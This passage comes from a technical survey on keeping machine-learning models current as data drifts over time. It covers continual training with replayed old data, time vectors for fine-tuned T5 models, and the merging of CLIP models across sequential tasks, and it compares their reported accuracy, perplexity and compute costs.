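Replaying old data greatly improved accuracy on earlier years. With a little more computing, the updated model nearly matched a retrained one, which took about 2.7 times as much compute. Updating this way keeps a model current, but the choice of method made little difference on years after its training data, where all four methods were within 0.7 points of each other.

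Li and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model on 110 billion tokens (pieces of text) from the first month and divided its remaining training tokens equally among the other months. They compared these models with a series of seven models, one trained from scratch about every two years, that used 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

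The next table shows how far the larger models' perplexity was above or below that of a reference model trained on all months, so lower is better. The percentages are converted from the published differences in log-perplexity.

| Method | Tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 440 | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new and half old data, with a falling learning rate | 440 | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
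| Retrain about every two years | 1,160 | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Continual training can beat the reference because the reference used only 220 billion tokens. Mixing in old data almost eliminated forgetting and matched periodic retraining with 2.6 times less compute. The retrained series did worse on the current month because its latest model can be nearly two years old. On later months, all three methods were about 16% to 18% worse than the reference, with training only on new data doing slightly better than the other two.

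Larger models did not resist drift better. When both were trained only on new data with the same token budget, perplexity on later months was 16.6% above a same-size reference for the 1-billion-parameter model and 17.5% above for the 3-billion-parameter model. Lazaridou and colleagues found much the same in 2021 with far smaller models.

Whether old data helps depends on the subject. With half old data and a falling learning rate, perplexity on later documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, rose from 19% to 24% above the reference. For NumPy, a much older library, it fell from about 7% to 4% above the reference. Many of the old web pages predate PyTorch, so they take up training time without adding any information about it. Li and colleagues measured perplexity in these tests because accuracy-based versions were too noisy. A 16% rise in perplexity does not correspond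 to a fixed loss of classification accuracy.

### Adding and subtracting years

Another approach changes a model's parameters directly. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model T5 separately on each year of several datasets. They call the resulting change a time vector:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the pretrained model's parameters and θ_t is the parameters after fine-tuning on year t. Time vectors from nearby years point in similar directions, and the less similar two years' vectors are, the worse a model fine-tuned on one year does on data from the other.

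This makes it possible to fill gaps in a dataset. In predicting a politician's party from a tweet, a model fine-tuned on data from 2015 averaged an F1 score of 68.9 on data from 2016 to 2019, and one fine-tuned on data from 2020 averaged 69.7. Averaging the two models' vectors raised the score to 77.7, compared with 83.4 for models fine-tuned on the test years. Averaging needed no data from the years in between, but it needed data from before and after them, so it is interpolation rather than forecasting.

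For a later year k, Nylund and colleagues start with a task model from year j and add the change between two language models fine-tuned on unlabeled text from the two years:

τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM

This method improved results on later years for party prediction and news summarization, mostly with the larger versions of T5. It requires text from the target year, so it can update a model only after that text is available. The reported gains are also optimistic, because Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of the three α values and reported the best result for each target year. Rescaling the original vector with α₁ alone also helped on many tasks, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to time.

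Averaging all the yearly models into one worked badly. On party prediction with the smallest T5, the averaged model scored 60.8, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for a model trained on all years together. But TEA's equal-weight average of experts beat ERM on most datasets, probably because its experts start from a network already trained on all periods and stay close to it. The yearly T5 models each start from the pretrained model and learn from only one year.

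Nylund and colleagues also replaced parts of a 2015 model with the same parts of a 2020 model and tested the result on 2020 tweets. Replacing only the attention layers raised the score from 59.0 to 61.0, and replacing only the feed-forward layers raised it to 61.7. Replacing everything except the word embeddings raised it to 79.9, almost the score of the 2020 model. The layers evidently depend on one another, which is an argument against methods that adjust only one part of a network.

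### Merging models as new tasks arrive

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) study a wider range of ways to combine models in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* They updated a CLIP model in 20 steps with a fixed total computing budget, using 41 datasets for training and 22 others to check what the model had retained. At each step, they had to choose which parameters to start training from, which combination of past models to deploy, and which formula to merge them with.

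Fine-tuning the original model separately on each task and merging all the results did worse than continuing to train one model while replaying old data. Udandarao and colleagues compared nine merging techniques, some of them elaborate, and found at best marginal gains over a weighted average. The starting point and the choice of models to combine mattered much more than the technique. With larger models or more computing, merging outperformed a single model trained on all the tasks at once.

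These results concern the accumulation of skills and provide little evidence about temporal drift. The 20 steps add new tasks rather than later years of the same task, and the scores measure performance on tasks the model has already learned and on separate held-out datasets. The preference for a simple weighted average does agree with TEA's results on CLEAR-100. Running the same comparison on Garg and colleagues' yearly data, and scoring each merged model on the years that follow, could show whether this preference also applies to calendar time.
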